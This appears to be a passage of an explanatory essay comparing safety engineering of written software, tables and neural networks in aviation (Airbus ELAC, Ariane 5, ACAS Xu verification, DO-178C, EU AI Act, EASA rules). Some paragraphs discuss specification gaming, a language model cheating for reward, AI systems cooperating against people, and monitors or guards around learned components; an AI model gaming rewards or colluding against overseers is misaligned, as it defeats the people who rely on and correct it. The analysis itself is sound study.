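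Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (Airbus, 2025), an alert sent to airlines that day, identified a weakness in the ELAC B flight-control computer when it ran software version L104. Airbus considered earlier versions unaffected. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

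Dewi Daniels (2026), who helped write the airborne software standard DO-178C, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* how radiation can affect software. A single high-energy particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory or processor. Suppose a program stores an angle of 2 degrees as 200 hundredths of a degree, which is 0000000011001000 in binary. If a particle flips the fourth digit from the left, the number becomes 4,296, or almost 43 degrees.

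Airliners do not use the radiation-resistant chips often found in satellites, because those chips are larger, heavier and slower, and need more power. Aircraft designers rely mainly on redundancy. Three channels can do the same calculation, with any result that differs from the other two discarded. Software can add further protection. When Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of every critical value so that the program could restore a corrupted copy from the others. He suspects that L104 introduced a function without enough of this protection, but emphasises that outsiders can only guess.

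The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on the day of the Airbus alert. Airlines had to change the affected computers before an aircraft's next flight, but could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need the change. Newer aircraft could return to the previous software version, L103+, in a few hours at most, while some older ones needed replacement hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that Airbus later said fewer than 100 of the 6,000 still needed work.

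The evidence for the different parts of this account varies a good deal.

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The nose dropped without a command, injuring 22 people | American investigators |
| An ELAC malfunctioned | JetBlue's maintenance report. Airbus's preliminary assessment, which regulators repeat, calls it a possible contributing factor |
| L104 is vulnerable and earlier versions are not | Airbus, on whose assessment regulators acted |
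| Solar radiation can corrupt the data | Airbus. The American investigators' preliminary findings do not mention radiation |
| A particular value changed, and the software failed to catch it | Nobody has published this |

The American investigation was still open in late August 2026. In July, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive. It kept the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and allowed airlines to install approved later units. The new directive still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a possible contributing factor.

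Some of the passengers are suing JetBlue and Airbus. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they dispute the radiation explanation and point to the switch between ELACs. They also allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switches. These claims are unproven. Both explanations could be right, since corrupted data might have caused the switch.

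### What the repairs relied on

Investigators traced the Ariane 5 fault to a single conversion and the shutdown rule that made it fatal. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists repairs that follow directly from this: turning off the alignment function after lift-off, stopping the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and testing the unit's electronics on real trajectories. Engineers could also tell in advance that the first change would have limited effects, because the alignment function served no purpose in flight.

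To protect the fleet, Airbus had to know which software version was vulnerable, but not necessarily which line of code, because it had an earlier version that had already flown on these aircraft. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, an email discussion among safety engineers that includes Daniels (2025), Peter Ladkin said people were most surprised that the developers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong. The repair was quick because Airbus could go back to the earlier version.

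An earlier version of software is a safe choice only if its good record comes from the conditions in which people will use it. L103+ had already flown on A320s before it was reinstalled on them. The Ariane software also had a good record, but on a different rocket, and the engineers' trust in that record contributed to the accident. Going back to an earlier version also means losing whatever the newer one added.

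Developers of a learned model can also restore an earlier version, by reloading its weights, but they have more difficulty locating a fault and limiting the effects of a correction. Airbus's engineers can compare L104 with L103+ line by line and list every difference, whereas retraining a model to change one behaviour can alter many others. As with MCAS, though, readable code helps only if the people who approve it understand what it will do. If Airbus's assessment is right, the people who approved L104 missed one of its effects.

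### Is it the same failure as in AI?

Leveson, who blames most software accidents on flawed requirements, also argues that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its individual parts. A part can meet its specification and still help cause an accident through its interactions with other parts. The system also includes the people who write the requirements, approve changes and decide what to test.

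Ariane 501 fits her argument closely. The inertial unit shut down as its rule required, and the main computer steered according to the data it received. Someone who checked the unit against its specification would have passed it, because the specification left out the trajectory. Individual parts still matter, since protecting one more variable would have prevented this accident. But nobody could have known that this variable was dangerous without also knowing which rocket the unit would fly on.

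In 2026 a systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines argued that AI researchers have rediscovered an old problem under a new name, specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its objective but defeats the purpose. Safety engineers already assume that a machine will follow instructions literally, so they ask how it would fail under the stupidest or least convenient interpretation of their intent. On this view, a drone that strays into controlled airspace and a language model that cheats to earn its reward fail in the same way. Better rules alone will not solve the problem, because nobody can list every situation in advance. The engineer recommends restricting where systems operate, adding layers of protection and having independent people challenge the designers, but does not claim that these measures would solve AI alignment.

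The comparison is right that people leave things out of specifications, whether they are writing a shutdown rule or a reward. It is less convincing about how a system comes to exploit the omission. Ariane's software did not search for anything, and its flaw was harmless until engineers reused the software on a faster rocket. Training, however, searches for behavior that scores well. Suppose a device has a million possible controllers, and the ten with the highest scores exploit a loophole. A programmer who writes one sensible controller will almost certainly not write any of those ten, but a training process that is good at finding high scores will tend to arrive at one of them. Training can therefore make an exploit likely when it would be only a remote risk in hand-written software.

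Another reply is that when people write software, they can find the gap between intent and behaviour by reading the code and project documents. The unprotected conversion was in Ariane's code, the order to shut down was in its specification, and the trajectory was in the project's plans. Someone who compared all three would have foreseen the accident. This advantage is real but limited. The Board found that the sheer volume of documents effectively hid from outside reviewers the decision to leave the variables unprotected, and the source code gave no direct justification for it. Code and documents also help only those who are allowed to read them, which is why Daniels has to guess about L104.

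Some mistakes behind a learned system are also written down, such as a loophole in a reward that a careful reader may spot before training starts. The safety engineer's comparison works well in those cases. It fails for goal misgeneralisation, because the error is then not in any requirement, line of code or reward, and people have to look for it in the system's behaviour or weights.

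## Aircraft collision avoidance: one task done by rules, a table and a neural network

MCAS, Ariane 5 and the A320's flight computers all followed rules written by programmers, so they can't show what changes when a system learns its behaviour. Collision avoidance allows a closer comparison, because engineers have done it with written rules, with a table computed in advance, and with neural networks trained to copy the table. All three systems are narrow, in that they only warn of nearby aircraft and recommend a manoeuvre.

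### Written thresholds: TCAS II

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose current form is TCAS II. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude, and it uses the delay before each reply to calculate that aircraft's distance. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before the two aircraft meet. For example, two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds.

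Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, a traffic advisory at 48 seconds prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft are also too close in altitude, a resolution advisory gives the pilots an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Between 1,000 and 2,350 feet above the ground the thresholds are only 25 and 15 seconds, because aircraft near airports routinely fly closer together.

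The division is misleading when two aircraft converge slowly. If they are half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots, it gives them three minutes, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. The designers therefore added a minimum distance. Anyone can read and check rules like these, but somebody has to think of each awkward case and write a rule for it.

### A table of scores: ACAS X

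For the newer ACAS X family, engineers write down a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a cost for each bad outcome, including unnecessary alerts. A computer then works out the best action in every situation. Suppose a near-collision costs 1,000 points and an instruction to turn costs 10. If the chance of a near-collision is 2% flying straight and 0.5% after a turn, the scores are

flying straight: −0.02 × 1,000 = −20

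turning: −10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = −15

Turning is better here, but if flying straight carried only a 1% risk, it would score −10 and the system should give no advice. The computer calculates the scores by dynamic programming, starting with the last moments of an encounter and working backwards, so that each score takes account of the best advice available later.

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes its table for horizontal manoeuvres. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, the table holds a score for each of five actions: "clear of conflict", and a weak (1.5 degrees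 per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. There are 120 million combinations, so the table holds 600 million scores.

Nobody chose those scores one by one. An engineer can look up any score and recalculate it from the model, but can't read the whole table the way they can read the thresholds of TCAS II. So the table had already lost some of the readability of written rules before anyone trained a network.

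### Why engineers replaced the table with networks

The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it out by a factor of 180, but it still needed over 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues wanted it under 120 megabytes so that it could run on existing aircraft computers, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores, and its roughly 600,000 weights fitted into 2.4 megabytes.

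When the two best actions have nearly equal scores, a small error in either score can change the advice. With ordinary training, which minimises the average squared error, the network kept only 72–74% of the table's turning advisories. Julian and colleagues then penalised errors more heavily when the errors lowered the best action's score or raised another's, and the figure rose to 90–94%. Across all situations in the table, the network's advice differed from the table's about 2% of the time.

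It was also 50 times slower than the table. The researchers replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each pairing of a vertical-separation time with a previous advisory. Only one of these has to run in a given situation, which made them slightly faster than the table. However, in simulation the first set had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One problem was a penalty in the table that made scores change abruptly, which a network reproduces badly. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a written formula.

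After a further change to the training, the networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. This difference is too small to show that the networks are safer, and they reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often than the table did. But they were about a thousandth of the table's size, with little apparent loss of safety.

### Checking every input at once

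Even millions of simulations test only a finite number of situations, while a network's inputs vary continuously. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed a method that can cover a whole range of inputs. They applied it to an early set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. These networks score each possible action, and the lowest score marks the best one.

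In this method, a property consists of a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. One property concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both travelling at 960 feet per second or more. The condition is that "clear of conflict" must not be the best action. The program, also called Reluplex, searches for an input in those ranges that breaks the condition. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the infinitely many inputs in the ranges.

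The hidden units make this difficult. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs that sum if it is positive, or outputs zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. If every unit were fixed as on or off, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard methods could check whether they have a solution in the ranges. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a 91-digit number.

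An invented network with two units is small enough to check by hand. Its input *d* is the distance to an intruder in thousands of feet.

A = max(0, 3 − *d*)

B = max(0, 1 − *d*)

score = A − 2B

The system alerts if the score is at least 1. The property to check is that it alerts whenever the intruder is within 2,000 feet. A counterexample would be a value of *d* between 0 and 2 with a score below 1.

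| Unit A | Unit B | Where this happens between 0 and 2 | Score there | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | *d* below 1 | (3 − *d*) − 2(1 − *d*) = 1 + *d* | No, the score is at least 1 |
| On | Off | *d* from 1 to 2 | 3 − *d* | No, the score is at least 1 |
| Off | On | Nowhere | – | – |
| Off | Off | Nowhere | – | – |

The property therefore holds at every distance in the range. The solver can rule out the last two rows together, because 3 − *d* is at least 1 throughout the range and A must be on.

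If training had given B a weight of 3 instead of 2, the score with both units on would be 2*d*, which is below 1 at any distance under 500 feet. At 250 feet, the score would be 0.5 and the system would give no alert. It would still have passed tests at 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 feet.

Reluplex delays splitting into cases. It tries a set of values, repairs any that break a constraint, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other units. After splitting on about 10% of the units, it could often settle the rest without further splitting.

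Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, including these five:

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder close and head-on | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst action | Counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks |
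| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Weak left or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found |

The last counterexample was a real error: the network's output disagreed with the table for an intruder behind the aircraft and flying in much the same direction. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 counterexamples arose because these networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the fault was in the property.

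Some of the proofs show less about safety than others. In the head-on case, the aircraft are closing at 1,920 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second, too late for any turn to help. The proof rules out an absurd output, but it doesn't show that the advice comes in time. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, with checks to keep the errors small, so its proofs weren't strictly guaranteed.

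### How far verification has scaled

An annual competition now compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample in the rest. The tasks included 186 on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original checks took from seconds to days.

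α,β-CROWN begins by calculating a range for the output, and splits into cases only if that range is too wide to settle the question. In the invented network, A lies between 1 and 3 and B between 0 and 1, so the crudest version of this puts the score between −1 and 3. That proves nothing, but splitting on B is enough to finish the proof. The same tool came first in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, include its developers' account of a new technique that more than halved the running time for checking the stability of some neural-network controllers.

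The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million weights, over ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but the questions about it were much narrower. Each was about whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph could change its label, whereas an ACAS Xu property can cover every position of an intruder within 60,000 feet. Even these narrower questions can be too hard. When one researcher ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 of them, spread across six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, it ran out of time on 5% overall and on 14% for one of the classifiers.

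In one set of tasks, a language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network with 128 hidden units uses the list to classify the sentence, for instance as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The tools verify only the second network, so their proofs don't cover the language model.

The tools themselves can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from one tool that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, but only one such answer from the winning tool. The researchers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

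### What made proof possible, and what it leaves out

Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, all physical quantities with known limits. Engineers can also specify in numbers what it should do and compare its output with the table. Few learned systems have such a detailed specification. Learning introduced errors, such as the disagreement with the table, but engineers could look for them systematically. The network can only output one of five advisories, so it can't bypass its operators. These networks are evidence that learned behaviour alone doesn't make a system hard to contain.

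The comparison is most direct between the table and the networks, because these versions of ACAS Xu all give horizontal advice, while TCAS II gives vertical advice. The comparison also provides little evidence about larger networks, which may be too big to check even if their task is narrow.

None of the proofs shows that the encounter model matches real traffic. In the earlier example, suppose the model's estimate of the risk of flying straight is 1% but the true risk is 2%. The table will then recommend no turn when a turn would be better, and a network that copies the table perfectly will do the same, so checking one against the other would not reveal the error. Engineers would have to compare the model with recorded flights, and repeat the comparison if drones began to fly differently. Katz and colleagues also left open whether following the advice prevents collisions, and suggested combining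 their method with earlier work on that question.

### Would anyone use a general system for a narrow job?

In an online discussion of general AI, an engineer who had worked on a self-driving car predicted that companies would turn general systems back into narrow ones before giving them control of anything important. He expected companies to train a smaller model to copy the general one, restrict its inputs and freeze its weights. He said that good engineers choose the simplest part that works. He had often used a microcontroller (a small, single-purpose computer) instead of a $5 computer running Linux because it was more reliable and cheaper. In the self-driving car, a microcontroller took over from the AI model under certain conditions.

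The engineer was replying to a writer who compares general AI with a universal computer, because such an AI could pursue any goal just as the computer can run any program. The writer agreed that narrower systems would sometimes save money, but expected general AI to outperform both humans and narrow AI. The engineer answered that cost wasn't his point. He said that if a general system crashed a bus, nobody could work out why, and the only remedy would be more practice at the situation in which it crashed. Such systems might also cooperate with one another against people. He thought competent engineers would therefore not give them authority without some protection. The writer did not expect this restraint to last, and thought people would most likely lose control.

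The writer and the engineer were partly answering different questions, since the writer was predicting which systems would perform best and the engineer was describing which ones a careful company would trust. ACAS Xu supports the engineer's view where buyers need certification, because its developers worked hard to fit a narrow system onto existing hardware. Where nobody checks products before sale, competition could favour whichever system does more.

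The writer also expected general AI to build specialised tools for particular problems. One example is Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, largely built it under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. A general system can thus design a narrow product that does the job, and people can test that product before they use it.

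### The simple backstop

The engineer's microcontroller is an example of a backstop, a simple controller that takes over when the main system reaches a set limit. For a car, the limit can come from the distance it needs to stop. At speed *v*, with a delay of *t* before the brakes act and a deceleration of *a*, that distance is

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. If an obstacle comes within that distance, the backstop cuts off the main system and applies the brakes.

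Rushby, who proposed a monitor of this kind, argues that the combination should be much safer than the main system alone. In the simplest case, the pair fails only if the main system fails and the monitor has a fault, so the two small probabilities multiply, as they do for units that break independently. This requires the monitor to be different from the main system. Ariane 5's two inertial units did not get this benefit because they ran the same software.

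In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that, in general, engineers should place as little trust as possible in learned components and surround them with guards, some of which are conventional software, because nobody can currently understand learned components well enough to be confident that they contain no faults. A simple guard is also easier to test convincingly. If reviewers are already 95% confident that it has no faults, and it runs for some number of hours without failing, it is likely to run for ten times as long again without failing, which is far longer than testing alone could justify.

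ACAS Xu is a partial exception to their pessimism, because researchers did prove some properties of its networks. But ten properties don't completely specify how the networks should behave. Guards can also be combined with proofs. For example, engineers could turn the head-on property into a guard that rejects "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is close and straight ahead.

A guard works only if people can list the unsafe states beforehand, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby say this strategy needs well-defined safety requirements. The guard also has to detect those states in time and have a safe action available. Braking usually works for a car, but an aircraft can't stop in flight.

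Detection is often the hardest part. Rushby says that monitors would surely have prevented several fatal crashes of automated cars, including one in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. A monitor could have prevented that crash only if it had detected her when the main system did not respond correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards may need AI to perceive the world, and suggest protecting those guards with simpler or different ones, with conventional software at the last level.

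Even listing the unsafe states is difficult for a general-purpose agent. A guard can block access to a network or cap a payment, but the same email might be a routine reply or part of a fraud, depending on what the recipient believes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore rely more on resilience for general-purpose AI, accepting that some failures will happen and preparing to recover from them. They add that this isn't enough for harms that are irreversible or too large to accept even once.

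## How European law and aviation regulators separate the two

No airline can fly with a trained network until a regulator approves it, whatever engineers have proved about the network or built around it. Regulators designed their approval process for software written by programmers, and it depends on documents that a trained network doesn't have. European lawmakers and aviation authorities have therefore had to decide which software counts as AI and what extra evidence to require for it.

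### How regulators approve written software

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known as ED-12C in Europe. An international committee wrote it, and both the FAA and EASA accept it as the normal way to show that such software is fit to use. Engineers first assign the software a level based on the worst result its failure could have, from A (catastrophic, such as a crash) to E (no effect on safety). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

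The engineers then write requirements for what the software must do, break them down until they are detailed enough to program from, and write the code. Reviewers check that every requirement is implemented in code and that all the code traces back to a requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements, because a test written from the code could pass even if the code didn't meet the requirements. Finally, they measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some of it never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

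At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both ways. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a nose-down rule acts only if the flaps are up *and* the pilot is flying by hand *and* the angle of attack is high. Four tests are enough:

| Flaps up | Flying by hand | Angle high | Correct result |
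|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Trim |
| No | Yes | Yes | Do nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Do nothing |
| Yes | Yes | No | Do nothing |

Each of the last three rows differs from the first in one condition. If a programmer had typed "or" in place of either "and", at least one row would give the wrong result. But if the requirement itself is wrong, as with MCAS, the code can pass every test.

### What is missing when the behaviour is in the weights

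Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why several of these steps fail for a neural network. All three work for aerospace companies that want regulators to approve such systems.

| Step | With written code | With a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Write requirements | They state the intended behaviour | Engineers can require a certain accuracy, but much of the intended behaviour is only in the training data |
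| Trace requirements to code | Every line has a reason | Nobody can give the reason for a particular weight |
| Test against requirements | Shows that the code meets each one | Still possible, but says little about untested inputs |
| Measure coverage | Finds code that no test ran | One test can give 100% |

Coverage loses its meaning because a network is a short program that multiplies and adds the same long list of numbers for every input. In the earlier two-unit network, a single weight of 3 instead of 2 stopped the alert at very close range. One test at 1,500 feet would have used every weight without revealing the error.

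DO-178C still works for the program that runs the network. Engineers also have to show that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's small computer as on the powerful machines they used to train it. But none of this explains why the weights are right. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* similarly describes the existing rules for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

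### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

More testing can't fill this gap, for written or learned software. Regulators usually express the billion-hour target that Rushby describes as a rate of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. If a system fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running for *t* hours without failing is

e^(−λ*t*)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, testers must run the system for so long that one with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through. That takes

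*t* = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

The test would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand. If the system fails and engineers change the software, they have to restart the test. A more realistic test of 100,000 hours without failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000 per hour, a limit 30,000 times higher than the required rate.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument standard. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also showed that writing several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem, because confirming that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that an observer whose only evidence is *s* hours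 without failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without failure at about *s* / (*s* + *t*). After 100,000 hours without failure, this gives even odds of doubling the record, which agrees with Rushby's figure, and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a further billion hours.

These formulas apply in the same way to hand-written and learned software, so the two differ only in what other evidence reviewers can use.

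### The line in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to software of every kind, so it defines AI systems in general terms. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Such a system must have some autonomy but need not adapt after people start using it, so a network with frozen weights still counts. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems that automatically carry out operations using rules defined solely by people.

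The word "infer" in the AI Act's definition is mainly what separates AI from fixed-rule automation. EASA's first AI roadmap counted as AI any technology that appeared to emulate human performance, which could include an ordinary autopilot. Its March 2024 concept paper used wording from a 2021 draft of the Act about technology that generates outputs for objectives set by people, which MCAS also did. MCAS, TCAS II and Ariane's guidance software clearly fall outside the Act's final definition.

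Other cases are less clear, and in February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

| System | AI under the guidelines? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Medical expert system that reasons from knowledge doctors supplied | Yes | It infers conclusions from encoded knowledge |
| Chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a written formula | No | It uses a classical heuristic |
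| Learned component that speeds up part of a weather simulation | No | It approximates an established calculation |
| Forecast that simply repeats the past average | No | The prediction is too basic |

The chess program and the expert system are hard to separate on principle, because both derive new conclusions from knowledge that people supplied. The weather component is excluded even though it learned from data. The Commission excludes some systems that infer because they have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output, so the boundary is partly a matter of degree.

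The ACAS Xu networks are hard to classify. They learned their weights from data, but only to reproduce a table that engineers had calculated by an established method. A manufacturer could argue that they belong with the weather component. A regulator could answer that they need extra checks because learning introduced errors the table didn't have.

The definition affects aircraft less directly than most products, because the Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. However, Article 108 requires new aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. EASA proposes those rules.

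### What EASA asks for instead

EASA replaces the missing evidence with learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the network meets its requirements and copes with inputs it hasn't seen. EASA had already argued in a 2021 paper, quoted by Aviation Today (2021), that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning.

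Suppose a company wants a network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. Its engineers would begin by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work, perhaps paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. They would collect pictures covering those conditions, check the labels, and keep some out of training for later tests. After training, they would measure the network's errors on those test pictures, estimate how well the result would carry over to real flights, and test the network on blurred or otherwise disturbed images. Then they would install it on the aircraft's computer and check that it still worked the same way. They would also record which data and training run produced each version, so that investigators could trace a fault.

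*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned online summary of EASA's latest concept paper, says EASA treats the design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a requirement, but they can show that it occurred under conditions for which they had evidence. According to the summary, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of such a system and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty.

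The same arithmetic as before shows the limits of this evidence. If the runway network makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent pictures, its makers can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than about one in 1,000. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would take 3 million pictures without a mistake. At ten pictures a second, even that rate would mean a mistake about every 28 hours. Many of those mistakes would be harmless because the next picture would correct them, but the rate is still far above one failure in a billion hours.

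EASA planned to start by keeping learned components out of software at levels A and B, and by accepting only networks that people train on labelled examples before installation. The FAA is also cautious, but prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It uses a small network to suggest a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is only level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough, with no allowance for the network being a small part of a larger system.

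EASA also classifies AI by how much authority people give it. In an overview for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists four levels:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.
- Level 1 helps a person perceive, analyse or decide.
- Level 2 makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight.
- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention.

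According to the overview, merely placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and it matters whether that person can realistically do what is expected when things go wrong. Boeing needed to consider this for MCAS, which wasn't AI. The levels apply only to AI, but fixed-rule software shares the danger they address.

### Symbolic AI blurs the split between rules and learning

The latest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, extends EASA's framework to Level 3. EASA (2026) announced in June that the paper also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from facts and rules that people have encoded. EASA had already noticed that aviation's strict safety standards were pushing some companies towards symbolic methods.

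Symbolic AI sounds like fixed-rule automation, but EASA distinguishes it from a program in which people write out and can trace every rule. Consider three invented entries in a knowledge base:

1. If the air is below freezing and the aircraft is in cloud, ice is likely.
2. If ice is likely and the wing heater has failed, the wing may stall early.
3. If the wing may stall early, lower the angle-of-attack limit.

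When an aircraft with a failed heater enters freezing cloud, a reasoning program applies all three entries and lowers the limit, although no single entry links cloud to the limit. This is easy to foresee with three entries. With thousands of entries and 40 yes-or-no facts, the facts alone can combine in about a trillion ways, and a reviewer could read every entry without foreseeing every conclusion.

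A simple split between rules and learning combines two separate questions, whether people wrote what the system knows and whether they could foresee what it would do. For a simple flight-control rule, the answer to both is usually yes, and for a large trained network it is usually no. For a large symbolic system, people wrote what it knows but often could not foresee what it would do. Such a system can also list the entries behind each conclusion, which makes a failure much easier to investigate.

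### Where the rules stand

As of early October 2026, Europe has a definition of AI in law but no finished set of aviation rules for it.

| Text | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 |
| Commission guidelines on the definition | Published February 2025, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published 3 June 2026. The deadline for comments was 12 August |
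| NPA 2025-07, EASA's first proposed AI rules | Published 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the joint industry standard | Still a draft |

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal also covers systems that learn from data with or without labels. AVweb reported from EASA's September conference that a second proposal would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA had planned it for 2026.

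The joint standard is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for written code. EUROCAE, the European standards body, is developing it with the American body SAE International and has repeatedly postponed it. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

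The FAA's more basic objection is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants measurements of the network itself, such as its expected error and how much its output shifts when an input changes slightly. This is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. But measurements cover only the conditions tested, so the FAA also needs evidence that the data cover the whole design domain.

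### Will AI become safe the way jet engines did?

LeCun thinks patient engineering will solve these problems, as it did for jet engines. In his interview with TIME, he responded to the fear that a slightly flawed superintelligent system would take over as soon as somebody switched it on. He compared this to planning the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping all the tests, and putting a thousand people on board, which nobody would be stupid enough to do. Jets became safe through decades of adjustment, using engineering that most people wouldn't understand. He argued that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Since nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system, nobody can yet work out how to make it safe.

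*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a slide in which LeCun likens worrying about superhuman AI now to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He accepts that slight mistakes may hurt some people along the way, as they did with cars and planes. He doesn't expect today's language models to become safe by this route. He considers them uncontrollable, but too weak to be a threat. He wants a different design with built-in objectives, so that the system cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He told TIME that choosing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others claim. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he later compared the risk of AI to that of aeroplanes, which people manage through careful engineering and regulation.

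The early jet airliners support part of his case. Two de Havilland Comets broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage and repeatedly pressurized a fuselage in a water tank until it burst. They found metal fatigue, and manufacturers designed later aircraft to account for it. This worked because investigators could test the fuselage by itself, and because the rest of the aviation industry survived the crashes and could use the result.

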